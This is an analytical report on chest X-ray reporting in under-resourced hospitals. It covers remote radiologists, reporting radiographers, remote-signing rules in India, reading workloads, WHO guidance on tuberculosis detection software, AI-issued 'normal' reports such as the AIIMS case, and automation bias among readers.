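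Remote radiologists bring specialist training to a hospital that cannot recruit it, but they depend on the request form and the network. One Ghanaian doctor interviewed by Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues had waited up to 72 hours for reports at one hospital and 24 to 48 hours at another. *Telemedicine and the European Health Data Space* summarises a programme that collected lung CT scans from 239 medical centres in 12 European and Asian countries. Transmission errors, which staff fixed, affected 7.1% of its 703 patients, and the programme met its target of reporting within five business days in 88.2% of cases. Five days may be acceptable for a slow scarring disease of the lungs, but a report that late would be useless for a collapsed lung.

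Talking to the radiologist is harder at a distance too. *Radiology Access in Rural Germany* reports a survey from a well-funded setting, where 79.2% of referring doctors rated teleradiology at least four stars out of five, although most reported little or no use of it in their region. The referring doctors worried about poor communication with the radiologist, while the radiologists were more concerned about technical failure. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists has refused to support fully remote job plans for consultants, except in exceptional circumstances, because imaging teams need leaders on site (AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR voices opposition to full-time remote working*). A district hospital cannot insist on having a radiologist on site, but it can name a local person to decide when to repeat a poor image and to chase missing reports.

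Whether remote reporting or an in-house radiologist is cheaper depends on the number of scans. 5C Network, the Bengaluru company whose triage software runs in BPL's X-ray machines, also sells remote reporting. By its account, Indian firms charge 200 to 800 rupees per study, with X-rays cheapest, and an in-house radiologist costs 1.8 to 3 million rupees a year. It says that paying per scan is almost always cheaper below roughly 500 scans a month. At those salaries, breaking even at 500 scans implies a price of 300 to 500 rupees each. A hospital that takes only X-rays, at 200 rupees each, would break even at 750 to 1,250 a month. These figures come from a company that sells remote reporting, and the comparison matters only where a radiologist would accept the post.

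### What radiographers can do and what they may sign

South Africa has about 8,000 radiographers, eight for every radiologist. Many rural hospitals keep the same radiographers for years, while junior doctors work there on short contracts. *Towards task shifting?* (du Plessis and Pitcher, 2015) tested nine radiographers with more than ten years' experience and eight medical officers with less than three on the same 40 limb X-rays at a large public hospital in the Western Cape. Three consultant radiologists had agreed that 30 of the images showed a fracture and ten were normal. The readers had 30 seconds to decide whether each image showed a fracture, and knew only that the patient had a recent injury.

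| | Radiographers | Medical officers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.5% | 67.8% |
| Sensitivity | 86.3% | 68.7% |
| Specificity | 65.0% | 65.5% |

The radiographers missed about one fracture in seven and the medical officers nearly one in three. Both groups reported fractures in about a third of the normal images, although ten normal images are too few to measure specificity well. The difference in missed fractures may be due as much to experience as to profession, since the test did not include any senior doctors or newly qualified radiographers.

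The gap in accuracy also depends on how many of the images show a fracture. Three-quarters of the test images did, which favours the group that is better at finding fractures. If only one image in five showed a fracture, the same sensitivity and specificity would give the radiographers an accuracy of about 69% and the medical officers 66%. The radiographers would still find more of the fractures, which is a better reason to use them than their higher accuracy.

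Neither group came near the 95% accuracy that du Plessis and Pitcher accept as the requirement for clinical practice. They therefore recommend a pilot that trains selected radiographers and lets them report only if they reach 95%. European radiographers with extra training have matched radiologists on such images, but the South African test does not show how well radiographers would report chest X-rays, where the range of possible findings is much wider.

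The law is another obstacle. The researchers could not run their test on live cases because reporting was outside South African radiographers' scope of practice. *Doctors' perspectives on the quality of medical imaging in public hospitals* still treats reporting by radiographers as an option to develop, and adds that many radiographers are sceptical. Ghana does not authorise radiographers to issue formal reports either. Britain has allowed it for some years, and its colleges of radiographers and radiologists jointly publish a framework for reporting limb and joint injuries. According to *What place for radiographers?*, the radiologists' college for Australia and New Zealand opposes the practice, partly on the ground that Australia has enough radiologists, an argument few African countries could make.

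Where radiographers may not sign, they can help the person who does. In Ghana some already give a preliminary evaluation of the image, and doctors in the interviews wanted more of this. A hospital could ask an experienced radiographer to write "possible fracture, distal radius" on a form that travels with the image. The medical officer would then look at the wrist again, decide, and sign. The hospital should keep the note on file so that anyone reviewing the case later can tell whether the doctor overruled it.

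### One radiologist for seven clinics in Lesotho

The Lesotho service began with five remote clinics. Partners In Health's *6 Tech Innovations Improving Tuberculosis Care* (2026) reports that it now has seven rural facilities and one full-time radiologist, based in Maseru.

The software returns its tuberculosis score in less than a minute, so a clinic can order a sputum test while the patient is still there and leave the diagnosis to the radiologist. The radiologist works in qTrack, a web platform linked to the software. Soreta and colleagues say that each report goes to both the clinic and consultants in the capital.

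The organisation also runs three X-ray trucks, each with a doctor, two nurses, a laboratory technician and an X-ray assistant. The doctor reviews the images on a mobile phone. Small nodules are hard to see on a phone, so this reading should count as preliminary. Between September 2025 and February 2026 the teams screened 2,237 people, tested 1,712 and diagnosed tuberculosis in 47, or about 2%. Some of the other 98% may have had other conditions. *Incidental radiological findings during clinical tuberculosis screening in Lesotho and South Africa* (Glaser, Bosman and colleagues, 2023) describes such findings, which a tuberculosis score alone would not show.

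One radiologist can sign for seven facilities because they produce few images. *Ministry of Health of Lesotho improves TB detection with Qure.ai's qXR*, an undated vendor case study, reports more than 6,000 scans since July 2022, of which about 1,100 suggested tuberculosis. Even if all 6,000 had been taken in one year, the radiologist would have had about 24 to report on each working day, which leaves time to read them properly and call a clinic about a doubtful case.

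The design has two weak points that another hospital should fix before copying it. With a single radiologist, reporting stops when that person is ill or on leave, so the service needs a named deputy. Removing patients' identities before upload protects their privacy, but the clinic must then match each report to the right patient. The radiologist also sees only the history the clinic sends. The clinic could send the patient's age, main symptoms and any previous tuberculosis treatment in one line without identifying anyone.

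### A commercial platform in India

5C Network runs remote reporting on a much larger scale. In *Bionic Radiology*, which shares its name with the company's model, 5C Network says that more than 400 radiologists registered with India's National Medical Commission sign over 20,000 studies a day for more than 2,000 hospitals, usually within about 30 minutes. The hospital pays per signed report. In February 2026, South First gave a lower figure of 10,000 scans a day. If the work were spread evenly, each radiologist would sign between 25 and 50 studies a day, which leaves time for real checking, but the company does not publish how evenly it spreads them.

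*Autonomous AI for Multi-Pathology Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Subramanian, Jaikumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's chest X-ray system. The software first confirms that the image is a chest X-ray and corrects any rotation. It then sorts normal images from abnormal ones and marks each suspected finding on the abnormal images. The radiologist accepts or rejects each finding, and the system logs the decision. A team of 100 annotators processes the corrections, and the company updates each model every three months. A second AI program checks the report before it goes out.

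Accepting and rejecting marks is quick, but it directs the radiologist's attention to what the software has found. If the software wrongly classes an X-ray as normal, the X-ray never reaches the marking stage, and the radiologist has to find the abnormality without a prompt. In a transcript from 5C Network (2026), Roopesh Deshmukh, a radiologist who runs a Mumbai clinic that uses the platform, told the broadcaster CNA that he has to "really check each and every word" before signing. A hospital that buys the service cannot see whether every radiologist on the panel is as careful. The company is paid per signed report, so it earns more when its radiologists work faster.

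The published results give limited reassurance. The system processed 157,369 chest X-rays in live use across 17 healthcare systems, and Subramanian and colleagues report sensitivities above 92% for every finding. But their table for this period gives a sensitivity of 100.35% for tuberculosis, which is impossible because a program cannot find more cases than there are. They also say that the software cut reporting times by up to 50%, but don't give the times. Their breakdown by age is more useful to a signer. It shows that the software separated normal from abnormal images less well in patients under 18 and over 75 than in those between.

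Buyers should also check whether the product includes a specialist's signature. The company says that a named specialist signs every report, but South First describes the software inside BPL's machines as handling normal chest X-rays automatically. Both can be true if the company means its reporting service and South First means machines that clinics use on their own. A clinic could easily buy the machine and assume that a specialist will sign its reports, so the contract should state who signs the normal results.

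### Registration and the Indian dispute over remote signing

A remote signer normally needs to be on the medical register that covers the patient's hospital. Otherwise, the local medical council may have no power over them. For example, if a South African hospital sends images to an unregistered radiologist abroad, nobody is answerable to the country's medical council for the radiologist's opinion. India's National Medical Commission Act also requires registration.

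Hospitals can cheaply check that each signer is registered by asking for their registration number and looking it up. The number should also appear on the report. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists proposed in a draft standard that every report give the author's name, professional status, registration body and registration number, including reports by teleradiologists and non-doctors. The final edition was published as *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025).

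Registration does not settle whether a doctor may sign from another city. The Indian dispute over this in 2025 was mainly about laboratories. Rohit Jain, a pathologist in Jaipur, objected to laboratory chains that process a sample in Hyderabad and send the results to a doctor 1,500 km away in Delhi, who authenticates them with a scanned signature. But he asked the National Medical Commission about "Pathology and Radiology lab reports", according to the full text of his question in South First's *Remote signing of lab reports* (2025). The Commission answered "No" on 3 January 2025. Its answer therefore appears to cover imaging, and Medical Dialogues' *Doctors cannot sign lab reports via remote authentication* (2025) reported it that way.

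The case for requiring a doctor on site is weaker in radiology than in a laboratory. A pathologist on site can inspect the sample and the analyser, but a remote radiologist sees the same X-ray as one on site, provided the clinic sends it at full quality rather than as a compressed phone picture. Jain's complaint about scanned signatures applies equally to radiology and laboratory reports. Anyone with access to the signature file can paste it into a report, so it does not prove that the doctor looked at anything. A personal login that records who opened the image and when is better evidence.

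Jain argues that the telemedicine guidelines allow remote work only as a consultation between two registered practitioners, under section 4.4. A cautious Indian hospital could organise its reporting that way. The local doctor would ask the remote radiologist for an opinion, file it, and sign the report. This would probably comply with even a strict reading of the Commission's reply, but it makes the local doctor answerable for an interpretation they could not make themselves. Most hospitals would do better to let the radiologist sign, and to ask their state medical council for written advice.

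### How many reports the signers can manage

Readers at a well-funded US hospital took an average of 189.2 seconds per radiograph unaided and 159.8 seconds with an AI draft. At those speeds, one person reading for six hours could finish about 114 examinations without drafts or 135 with them, and neither would be enough for a hospital that produced 300 a day.

| Time per examination | Examinations in six hours | Hours needed for 300 |
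|---|---|---|
| 189.2 seconds (unaided) | 114 | 15.8 |
| 159.8 seconds (AI draft) | 135 | 13.3 |
| 94.6 seconds (half the unaided time) | 228 | 7.9 |
| 72 seconds | 300 | 6.0 |
| 30 seconds | 720 | 2.5 |

The drafts save about two and a half hours a day, but the hospital needs three signers working six-hour sessions with or without them. With only one signer, 186 examinations go unreported each day without drafts and 165 with them. Even if software halved the reading time, which is the largest reduction in reporting time that 5C's researchers claim, one signer would still need almost two more hours each day.

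These estimates are probably optimistic for a low-resource hospital. They don't include time for slow uploads, phone calls from the ward or searches for an earlier image, and a medical officer may need longer than a US reader.

Adding signers is the most reliable solution, and they need not all be radiologists. Suppose 120 of the 300 daily examinations are limb X-rays after an injury. Where the law allows, a trained reporting radiographer could sign those in about 5.3 hours at the pace for AI-drafted reports. One radiologist could sign 135 of the other 180, leaving 45 for a remote service, which would cost 9,000 rupees a day at the lowest Indian price. Sending all 300 to the remote service would cost 60,000 rupees a day, or 18 million over 300 working days, which is at least twice the cost of three in-house radiologists. A hospital of this size should therefore recruit if it can and buy remote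 reports for the examinations its own staff can't cover.

A hospital that cannot add signers can use a triage tool or a simple rule, such as reading inpatients and children first, to get urgent images to the signer sooner. This does not shorten the queue. If 300 examinations arrive each day and 135 are signed, the signer will never reach the lowest-priority ones. The hospital should tell the treating doctors which kinds of examination will get no report, so that they read those images themselves instead of waiting.

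The remaining option is to leave some images unsigned. South First reports that 40% to 60% of chest X-rays show no abnormality. If all 300 examinations were chest X-rays and the hospital released half of them based on the software's reading alone, the other 150 would still take one signer 6.7 hours at the drafted pace, slightly too long for a six-hour session. They would probably take longer in practice, because abnormal images need more thought than normal ones.

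The remaining option is to read faster. In theory, one person spending 72 seconds on each report could sign all 300 in six hours without a break. The best available indication of how many errors this would cause is the South African fracture test, where readers had 30 seconds. If 60 of the 300 patients had a fracture, readers as accurate as the radiographers in that test would miss about 8 fractures a day, and readers as accurate as the medical officers would miss about 19. Each group would also report fractures in more than 80 of the 240 normal images. Those patients would need a splint, a second X-ray or a return visit, which would use up much of the time saved.

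Du Plessis and Pitcher think the time limit may have lowered accuracy, but they did not test the same readers at a slower pace, so nobody knows how many of these errors came from haste. A hospital could test the effect of speed on its own signers by having them read 100 old images at their normal speed and another 100 at the proposed speed, then comparing both sets of readings with an expert's. It could use the result to set the daily cap.

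## Releasing AI results that no radiologist has signed

On 14 November 2025, a chest X-ray report from the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) in New Delhi spread through Indian social media. Its header read "Verified/AI-Radiologist", and it classed the X-ray as normal. The software came from Qure.ai, the company whose CAD program the clinics in Lesotho use. Doctors argued about whether one of India's best-known public hospitals had begun releasing reports on X-rays that no radiologist had read.

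Unsigned normal release is the practice of sending out an examination that AI classifies as normal when no clinician has read the image. Small clinics more often have a nurse, a general doctor or a clinical officer (a clinician who diagnoses and treats patients without a full medical degree) act on a software score, for example by ordering a sputum test. The two practices carry different risks, so evidence that one is safe does not show that the other is.

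### The AIIMS report

The disclaimer at the bottom of the report contradicted the header. As quoted by MedBound Times, it described AI reports as "preliminary in nature and for the use of clinicians only" and stated that neither the hospital nor Qure.ai vouched for their accuracy. It told clinicians not to rely on the reports alone for a diagnosis or treatment plan, and to contact the radiology department with any queries. Whatever its legal effect, a disclaimer does little to help a busy doctor who reads "Verified" and "normal" at the top and doesn't read to the end.

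Public accounts of how the hospital uses the software conflict. The hospital posted its explanation on X, and Suvarankar Datta, the radiologist who called such reports legally invalid, gave his account in a video. SuperKalam's *More accurate, less workload*, a set of study notes for India's civil service exam, summarises a later newspaper article.

| Account | What the software is for | Who checks the image |
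|---|---|---|
| Hospital's statement | Sorting up to 1,000 chest X-rays a day | A radiologist, if there is a discrepancy, plus selected positives |
| Datta | A research study | A radiologist or clinician, before the patient gets a final report |
| Later newspaper article | Faster preliminary reports, especially at night and in emergencies | Radiologists and clinicians, before treatment decisions |

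By the hospital's account, a radiologist looks at an X-ray only after somebody notices a discrepancy. But if the software reports the X-ray as normal, there may be no other reading to compare it with, so the treating doctor would have to doubt the report and call the department. Reviewing selected positive results would not find abnormalities the software missed either.

The later account is consistent with the hospital's only if a treating doctor reading only the software's text counts as review "by radiologists and clinicians". Datta's account is harder to reconcile with the hospital's, because he says autonomous reports are allowed only in research with proper consent and ethics approval, whereas the hospital described a tool for managing its daily load. A study could run inside the routine service, but each patient, or a parent, would then have to consent.

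Releasing AI results without a radiologist's signature can be tempting because reading images takes so long. At the AI-assisted pace measured in the US, about 160 seconds per image, one reader would need 44 hours to read 1,000 X-rays.

SuperKalam's notes also describe the software as FDA-approved, with a sensitivity of 99.7%. The FDA, the American regulator, clears software for particular uses. One clearance covers triage for a collapsed lung and for fluid around the lung (AuntMinnie, *FDA clears Qure.ai's AI chest x-ray software*). Another covers marking positive findings to support emergency doctors, family doctors and radiologists (AuntMinnie, *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software*). Neither covers sending out a normal report that nobody has checked.

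The patient was reportedly five years old. Neither the disclaimer nor the hospital's statement gives the ages for which the tool is approved, so the public record does not show whether the software should have processed this X-ray. There is good reason to doubt that it should have, because children's chests look different from adults' and the World Health Organization does not recommend tuberculosis software for anyone under 15. The 5C Network software that Subramanian and colleagues tested, a different product, also did less well in patients under 18. A hospital can avoid the problem cheaply by setting its PACS to withhold images from the software based on the patient's date of birth.

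### What the World Health Organization recommends

Since 2021, WHO has accepted software as a replacement for human readers, but only for tuberculosis. In populations where it recommends tuberculosis screening, programmes may use computer-aided detection (CAD) "in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays of people aged 15 and older. This applies to screening, which looks for likely tuberculosis in people who may feel well, and to triage, which sorts patients by symptoms, risks and test results to decide what care they need next. The recommendation is conditional, meaning the right choice depends on local circumstances, and WHO rates the evidence as low certainty.

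For children under 15 who are close contacts of someone with tuberculosis, WHO recommends asking about cough, fever and poor weight gain, taking a chest X-ray, or both. A person has to read that X-ray because WHO's recommendation on computer-aided detection (CAD) does not cover children under 15.

In WHO's draft specification for manufacturers, *Screening and Triage of TB Using Computer Aided Detection Software* (2024), the software takes over the radiologist's decision, but a trained radiographer still takes an image of adequate quality and checks for implants and foreign objects that could cause a wrong result. The draft limits use to digital images, which excludes scanned film, and warns that severe chest deformity or extreme obesity can make results unreliable. Manufacturers must prove that the software is accurate but don't have to prove that it benefits patients, which WHO leaves to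 separate studies.

WHO updated its list of products in 2025 but kept the policy. *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), EATG's repost of WHO's announcement, reports that six products met WHO's standards after an independent evaluation. The minimum age is still 15, and people who screen positive still need a confirmatory test before treatment. A WHO guideline (2025) repeats the 2021 recommendation unchanged.

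Neither WHO's 2021 recommendation nor its 2025 policy statement sets a score above which everyone should have a sputum test, according to *Beyond overall accuracy*, a 2026 study of tuberculosis screening software. The study also notes that the sensitivity and specificity of a fixed score vary between countries. One likely reason, according to Scott (2025), is that chest X-rays are less specific where HIV and previous tuberculosis are common. Scars from earlier tuberculosis can look like active disease.

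Each programme therefore has to choose its own threshold, and its supply of sputum tests matters as much as the software. Suppose a team X-rays 1,000 people, 20 of whom have tuberculosis. At a low threshold, with 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity, the software flags 411 people, including 19 of the 20. At a higher threshold, with 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, it flags 213, including 17 of the 20. If the team has only 250 sputum tests and uses them in order of arrival, it will find about 12 patients at the low threshold before the tests run out. At the higher threshold, it can test everyone flagged and will find all 17. These figures assume a perfect sputum test, but the team would still find more patients at the higher threshold with a real one.

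### Why a tuberculosis score is not a "normal" report

A tuberculosis score covers one disease, and a laboratory can check it. If the software flags a healthy person, that person has an unnecessary sputum test and some worry, but the result will usually correct the mistake within days. A "normal" report is harder to check because it covers everything visible on the image, including cancer, heart failure, fractures and fluid. No single test can confirm it, and a patient who has been told that nothing is wrong is unlikely to get further tests.

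The sputum test corrects only false positives. A patient with tuberculosis and a low score gets no test, so the error goes unnoticed, just as it does when the AI wrongly reports an image as normal. Clinics can reduce this risk by also testing patients who have symptoms but a low score. WHO already recommends further evaluation of adults and adolescents living with HIV who have a current cough, fever, weight loss or night sweats.

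A nurse or clinical officer could follow rules like these:

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | Collect sputum before the patient leaves |
| Score below it, no symptoms | No sputum test; record "tuberculosis screen negative", not "normal chest" |
| Score below it, but a persistent cough, fever, weight loss or night sweats | Collect sputum anyway and ask a doctor to see the patient |
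| Patient under 15, or poor image | Ignore any score and ask a clinician to assess the patient |

The record should give the score, the threshold and the software version, and state whether anyone has read the image for other diseases. A note such as "Score 0.12, threshold 0.30, image not read by a clinician" fits on a clinic card, and the next doctor will not mistake it for a full report.

Findings that need immediate treatment require more caution, because there may be no time for a second test. If software flags a collapsed lung, a clinical officer who puts in a chest drain without examining the patient could injure someone whose lungs are fine. After such a flag, a clinician should examine the patient, and staff should call whoever can read the image.

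Written rules also have to be practical to follow during a working day. CNA's *From coughs to X-rays* (2026) describes AI tools reaching rural India, where already stretched health workers have to fit the technology into their routines. A nurse who has to type each score into a second system will probably stop doing so when the queue is long.

### Field evidence

Most evidence from poorer countries concerns tuberculosis. EMJ's *AI-Assisted Chest X-Rays in TB Detection Across LMICs* summarises a 2026 review of field experience by Vijayan and colleagues. AI assistance raised sensitivity for chest abnormalities by up to 26% and cut reading times by nearly a third. People were still reading the images, so these results do not show what happens when nobody does. EMJ adds that many of the studies come from organisations involved in developing the tools.

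*AI-CAD enhances pulmonary TB detection and yield in active case finding* (Frederick, Kubendiran and colleagues, 2025) describes community screening in Tamil Nadu from mobile units with digital X-ray machines. The AI software exceeded WHO's minimum target for accuracy. The researchers also compared AI-assisted screening with conventional screening in five districts, but those districts may have differed in other ways too. Some of the researchers work for DeepTek, which sells the software.

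WHO's draft excludes X-rays printed on film, which many hospitals still use. Researchers at the University of Gondar in Ethiopia photographed films with mobile phones and digital cameras and analysed the pictures with Qure.ai's qXR. According to AuntMinnie, the 498 images came from patients with tuberculosis symptoms who visited health centres in Ethiopia and Guinea-Bissau in 2017 and 2018. The software flagged 81 images as tuberculosis, and the radiologists flagged up to 99. The software's lower count could mean that it missed more patients or that it raised fewer false alarms, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

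The radiologists also often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.45 with one another and 0.56 with the software, so matching them is a modest achievement. *Bridging the analog divide* (2026) reports a better result for another program, Genki, which was more accurate than local human readers on both digital files and photographs of printed films. But the test conditions were highly controlled, unlike those of photographing a film against a window with a phone. Until a hospital has tested the software on its own photographs, it should treat a high score as a reason to order a sputum test but should not withhold the test because of a low score.

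Subramanian and colleagues make a much bolder claim, that 5C's software has an NPV of 99.9% for normal chest X-rays, so only one in 1,000 of its normal results is wrong. Bargava Subramanian, the first author, is 5C Network's chief AI and data officer, according to MIT SMR India's *How AI Is Rewriting India’s Diagnostic and Healthcare Landscape*. His position doesn't make the figure wrong, but the way the company checked the software's results is a serious weakness. In live use, the radiologists who judged the software had already seen its findings. If the software and the radiologist both missed a faint nodule, the image counted as a correct normal.

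A Danish test of another program, ChestLink, avoided this problem. According to AuntMinnie, two chest radiologists read the X-rays of 1,529 patients without knowing the software's result, and a third settled disagreements.

The Indian study does not give the share of X-rays that were abnormal, but its NPV of 99.9%, sensitivity of 99.6% and precision of 99.8% (the share of flagged images that were truly abnormal) imply a share of about 20%. Because these figures are rounded, it could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In a hospital where half the X-rays were abnormal, the same software would have an NPV of 99.6%, so one in 250 normal results would be wrong.

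The overall sensitivity is doubtful because it is higher than the sensitivity in every age group in the study (96.3% to 98.0%), which is impossible if the breakdown by age describes the same task. If it does, even the best age group's figures would give an NPV of about 98% in that hospital. About one in 50 normal results would then be wrong, 20 times the rate the company claims.

### How many abnormal X-rays a "normal" can hide

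Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a day, as AIIMS does at its busiest, and 300 are abnormal. At the 99.7% sensitivity quoted for the AIIMS tool, the software would miss about one abnormal X-ray a day, compared with 15 at 95% sensitivity. Over 300 working days, it would miss 270 at the higher sensitivity and 4,500 at the lower.

A service evaluation on Qure.ai's own website gives a figure between the two. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 96.88% and a specificity of 75.55%. The table applies those figures and some invented ones to 1,000 X-rays.

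| Abnormal X-rays | Sensitivity | Specificity | Abnormal, called normal | Normal, called normal | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99.7% | 50% | 1 | 350 | 99.7% |
| 300 | 96.9% | 75.6% | 9 | 529 | 98.3% |
| 300 | 95% | 50% | 15 | 350 | 95.9% |
| 50 | 95% | 50% | 2 or 3 | 475 | 99.5% |

The last two rows describe the same software. Its NPV rises from 95.9% to 99.5% only because fewer patients are ill. It still misses one abnormal X-ray in 20 and wrongly flags half the normal ones.

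Kumar and colleagues report the same effect. Their NPV was 99.43%, but it ranged from 88.96% to 99.54% as they varied the share of abnormal X-rays. At the lowest value, about three-quarters of the X-rays are abnormal and one normal result in nine would be wrong. A chest ward could have close to that share of abnormal X-rays. AIIMS said that it had tuned its algorithm for a high NPV, but a doctor can conclude little from that without knowing the sensitivity and the share of abnormal X-rays.

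NPV also gives every abnormality the same weight. A healed rib fracture and an early lung cancer each count as one miss, so a hospital should ask the vendor how many abnormalities the software missed and which ones.

### Regulators that allow unsigned normal reports

European certification already covers some autonomous reading. According to Sectra's *Oxipit*, the Lithuanian company Oxipit launched ChestLink in 2022, and it was the first product certified in Class IIb for autonomous chest X-ray analysis. Class IIb is the second-highest of Europe's four risk classes. Sectra, a Swedish imaging company, bought Oxipit in April 2026. ChestLink analyses adult chest X-rays, issues the normal reports automatically and sends the rest to a radiologist, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*.

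Its caution limits how much work it saves. In a Finnish study of 10,000 primary-care X-rays, described by Oxipit (2022), the software had a sensitivity of 99.8% and missed no critical findings, but it cleared only 36.4% of the normal X-rays (its specificity). If half of all X-rays are normal, it would remove about 18% from the queue, near the bottom of the 15% to 40% that Oxipit advertises. A hospital with 300 X-rays a day would have about 245 left to read, or almost 11 hours' work at the AI-assisted pace.

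In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received Class IIb certification for software that reports some screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) describes Vara's monitoring system, which tracks changes in equipment, cancer detection and recall rates at each site. If a measure moves outside set limits, the system can stop autonomous release at that site and return every examination to radiologists.

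Vara's main evidence is PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. AI-supported screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for standard reading by two radiologists, and recalled slightly fewer women for more tests. These were real cancers, but finding more of them does not prove that fewer women die. PRAIM also did not test unsigned release, because a radiologist was still responsible for every mammogram. The Finnish and Danish studies of ChestLink measured how accurately it sorted X-rays, not what happened to patients whose reports nobody signed.

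American regulators have been more cautious. In June 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designation to two programs that draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists to review (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). The designation speeds up FDA review but does not permit sale. A hospital in Africa or Asia can't simply rely on a European certificate, because the certificate does not replace local approval and is based largely on tests in places where patients can easily get a CT scan or a second appointment.

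### Missed disease and missing reports

The main argument for acting on unsigned results, given in South First, is that where doctors are very scarce, an immediate AI result is better than waiting days for a human reading. Whether that is true depends on what would otherwise have happened to the image.

The hospital in the earlier example has 300 X-rays a day and one signer, who can manage 135. We assume that half the X-rays are abnormal and that the signer starts with the ones the software flags.

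| Per day | No software | ChestLink's Finnish accuracy | 95% sensitivity, 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images the software calls normal | 0 | 55 | 83 |
| Abnormal images among those | 0 | Fewer than 1 | 7 or 8 |
| Abnormal images with a signed report | 68 | 83 | 88 |

Either program helps the signer reach more sick patients solely by sorting the queue, which the hospital could do without releasing any unsigned reports. Releasing unsigned reports changes only what the treating doctor hears about the images that the signer never reaches.

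A "normal" report on those images could help some patients and harm others. The weaker program reports 75 healthy patients' X-rays as normal, along with seven or eight abnormal ones. Without a report, the treating doctors would read all of these X-rays. If they were as accurate as the medical officers in the South African fracture test, they would find about five of the abnormalities. They would also see disease in about 26 of the 75 healthy patients, some of whom would get drugs, further tests or a hospital bed they didn't need. If the doctors instead trusted the software's report and didn't look, they would miss those five abnormalities but avoid the 26 false diagnoses. The fracture test used limb X-rays, so the true numbers for chest X-rays will differ, but the trade-off will be similar.

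The acceptable trade-off depends on the disease. Missing five healed fractures would be acceptable if it spared 26 people unnecessary treatment, but missing five cancers or cases of tuberculosis would not.

The label "Software found no abnormality. No clinician has read this image" is more accurate than "Verified" and avoids much of the trade-off. It gives the treating doctor the result and a reason to keep looking. The doctor can weigh the result against the patient's condition and ask for a signed report when the two don't fit. The label won't help if the doctor ignores it.

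### Conditions for unsigned release

Radiologists in rich countries also disagree about whether AI should interpret chest X-rays alone. At the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 meeting, Warren Gefter argued that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to do so. Saurabh Jha replied that doctors no longer use chest X-rays for diagnosis, so reading them no longer requires a medical degree. In an informal poll reported in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha.

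Jha's argument works best where CT scans are readily available. In a district hospital, the X-ray may be the only image a patient ever gets, so wrongly reporting it as normal matters more.

Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, told RSNA that AI can report autonomously only if it produces no hallucinations (statements with no basis in the image), its findings are consistent and there is a clear legal framework. She estimates that 15% to 20% of AI-written reports contain hallucinations, and she found rates from 5% to 55% across four models. These rates are too high for a hospital to send a report-writing model's drafts to a ward unsigned. They are less relevant to software that only sorts images into normal and abnormal, because it issues fixed sentences and so cannot invent details such as an earlier scan. Requiring that software to make no errors would still be too strict for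 a hospital whose current readers miss many abnormalities.

Supporters of release can probably accept narrow limits, since even ChestLink leaves most X-rays to a radiologist. A hospital could begin with adult outpatients who have no symptoms and need an X-ray for a job or visa. It should exclude children, inpatients, injured patients and anyone with a persistent cough. The law must also allow unsigned release, and Brazilian law, for example, probably does not allow doctors to do this.

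Sceptics should be able to accept release within those limits if the software passes a test on the hospital's own images. Oxipit starts each installation by running ChestLink on the customer's past X-rays, and *AI Enters the Radiology Department* reports that the company also evaluates the system in use before letting it run autonomously. A hospital whose old X-rays have no reports must first pay somebody to read them, so that there is something to compare the software's results with.

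The test also has to be large enough. If the software misses none of 300 abnormal images, the hospital can be 95% confident that the software misses fewer than about one in 100. A claim of 99.7% sensitivity would require about 1,000 abnormal images without a miss. Where 30% of X-rays are abnormal, a remote radiologist would have to read 1,000 X-rays for the smaller test and more than 3,000 for the larger one. The smaller test would cost 200,000 rupees at the lowest Indian price. The radiologist must not see the software's results, and the hospital should repeat the test after a major software update.

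Once release begins, an expert has to keep reading a sample of the images released as normal. The hospital should also name a person who can stop release the same day, and write down in advance what will trigger a stop, such as one missed collapsed lung or a new X-ray machine. Treating doctors need a way to have a person read any released image within a promised time. If nobody is available to do that reading, the hospital should use the software only to sort the queue, and only a clinician who has looked at an image should report it as normal.

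## Deciding when the reader sees the AI result

A clinician can look at every image and still sign a wrong report, because the software's result can change where they look and how they interpret a shadow. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the visible evidence contradicts it. Anchoring is the more general habit of adjusting a first answer too little. That answer can be the software's or the reader's own, so changing when the reader sees the software's result may only replace one anchor with another.

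### False alarms and false all-clears

Suppose a medical officer opens a chest X-ray and the software has drawn a box around a spot where a rib crosses a blood vessel. The officer looks at the box first. Without the box they would have passed over the spot, but now they need a reason to dismiss it. They know that missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary test, so they write "possible nodule" and the patient travels for a CT scan. Giving up a correct judgement because of a wrong automated cue is called a commission error. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) takes the term from earlier research on automation.

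A false all-clear leads to an omission error. For example, an X-ray shows a faint cancer behind the heart, but the software marks nothing. The officer has no box to question, sees nothing obvious in the lungs and stops searching early. They may never look behind the heart, where they could see that the software was wrong. If they do notice a faint shadow, they can use the all-clear to justify calling it normal.

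Inexperienced readers are especially prone to accept false alarms from AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable both with and without AI. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

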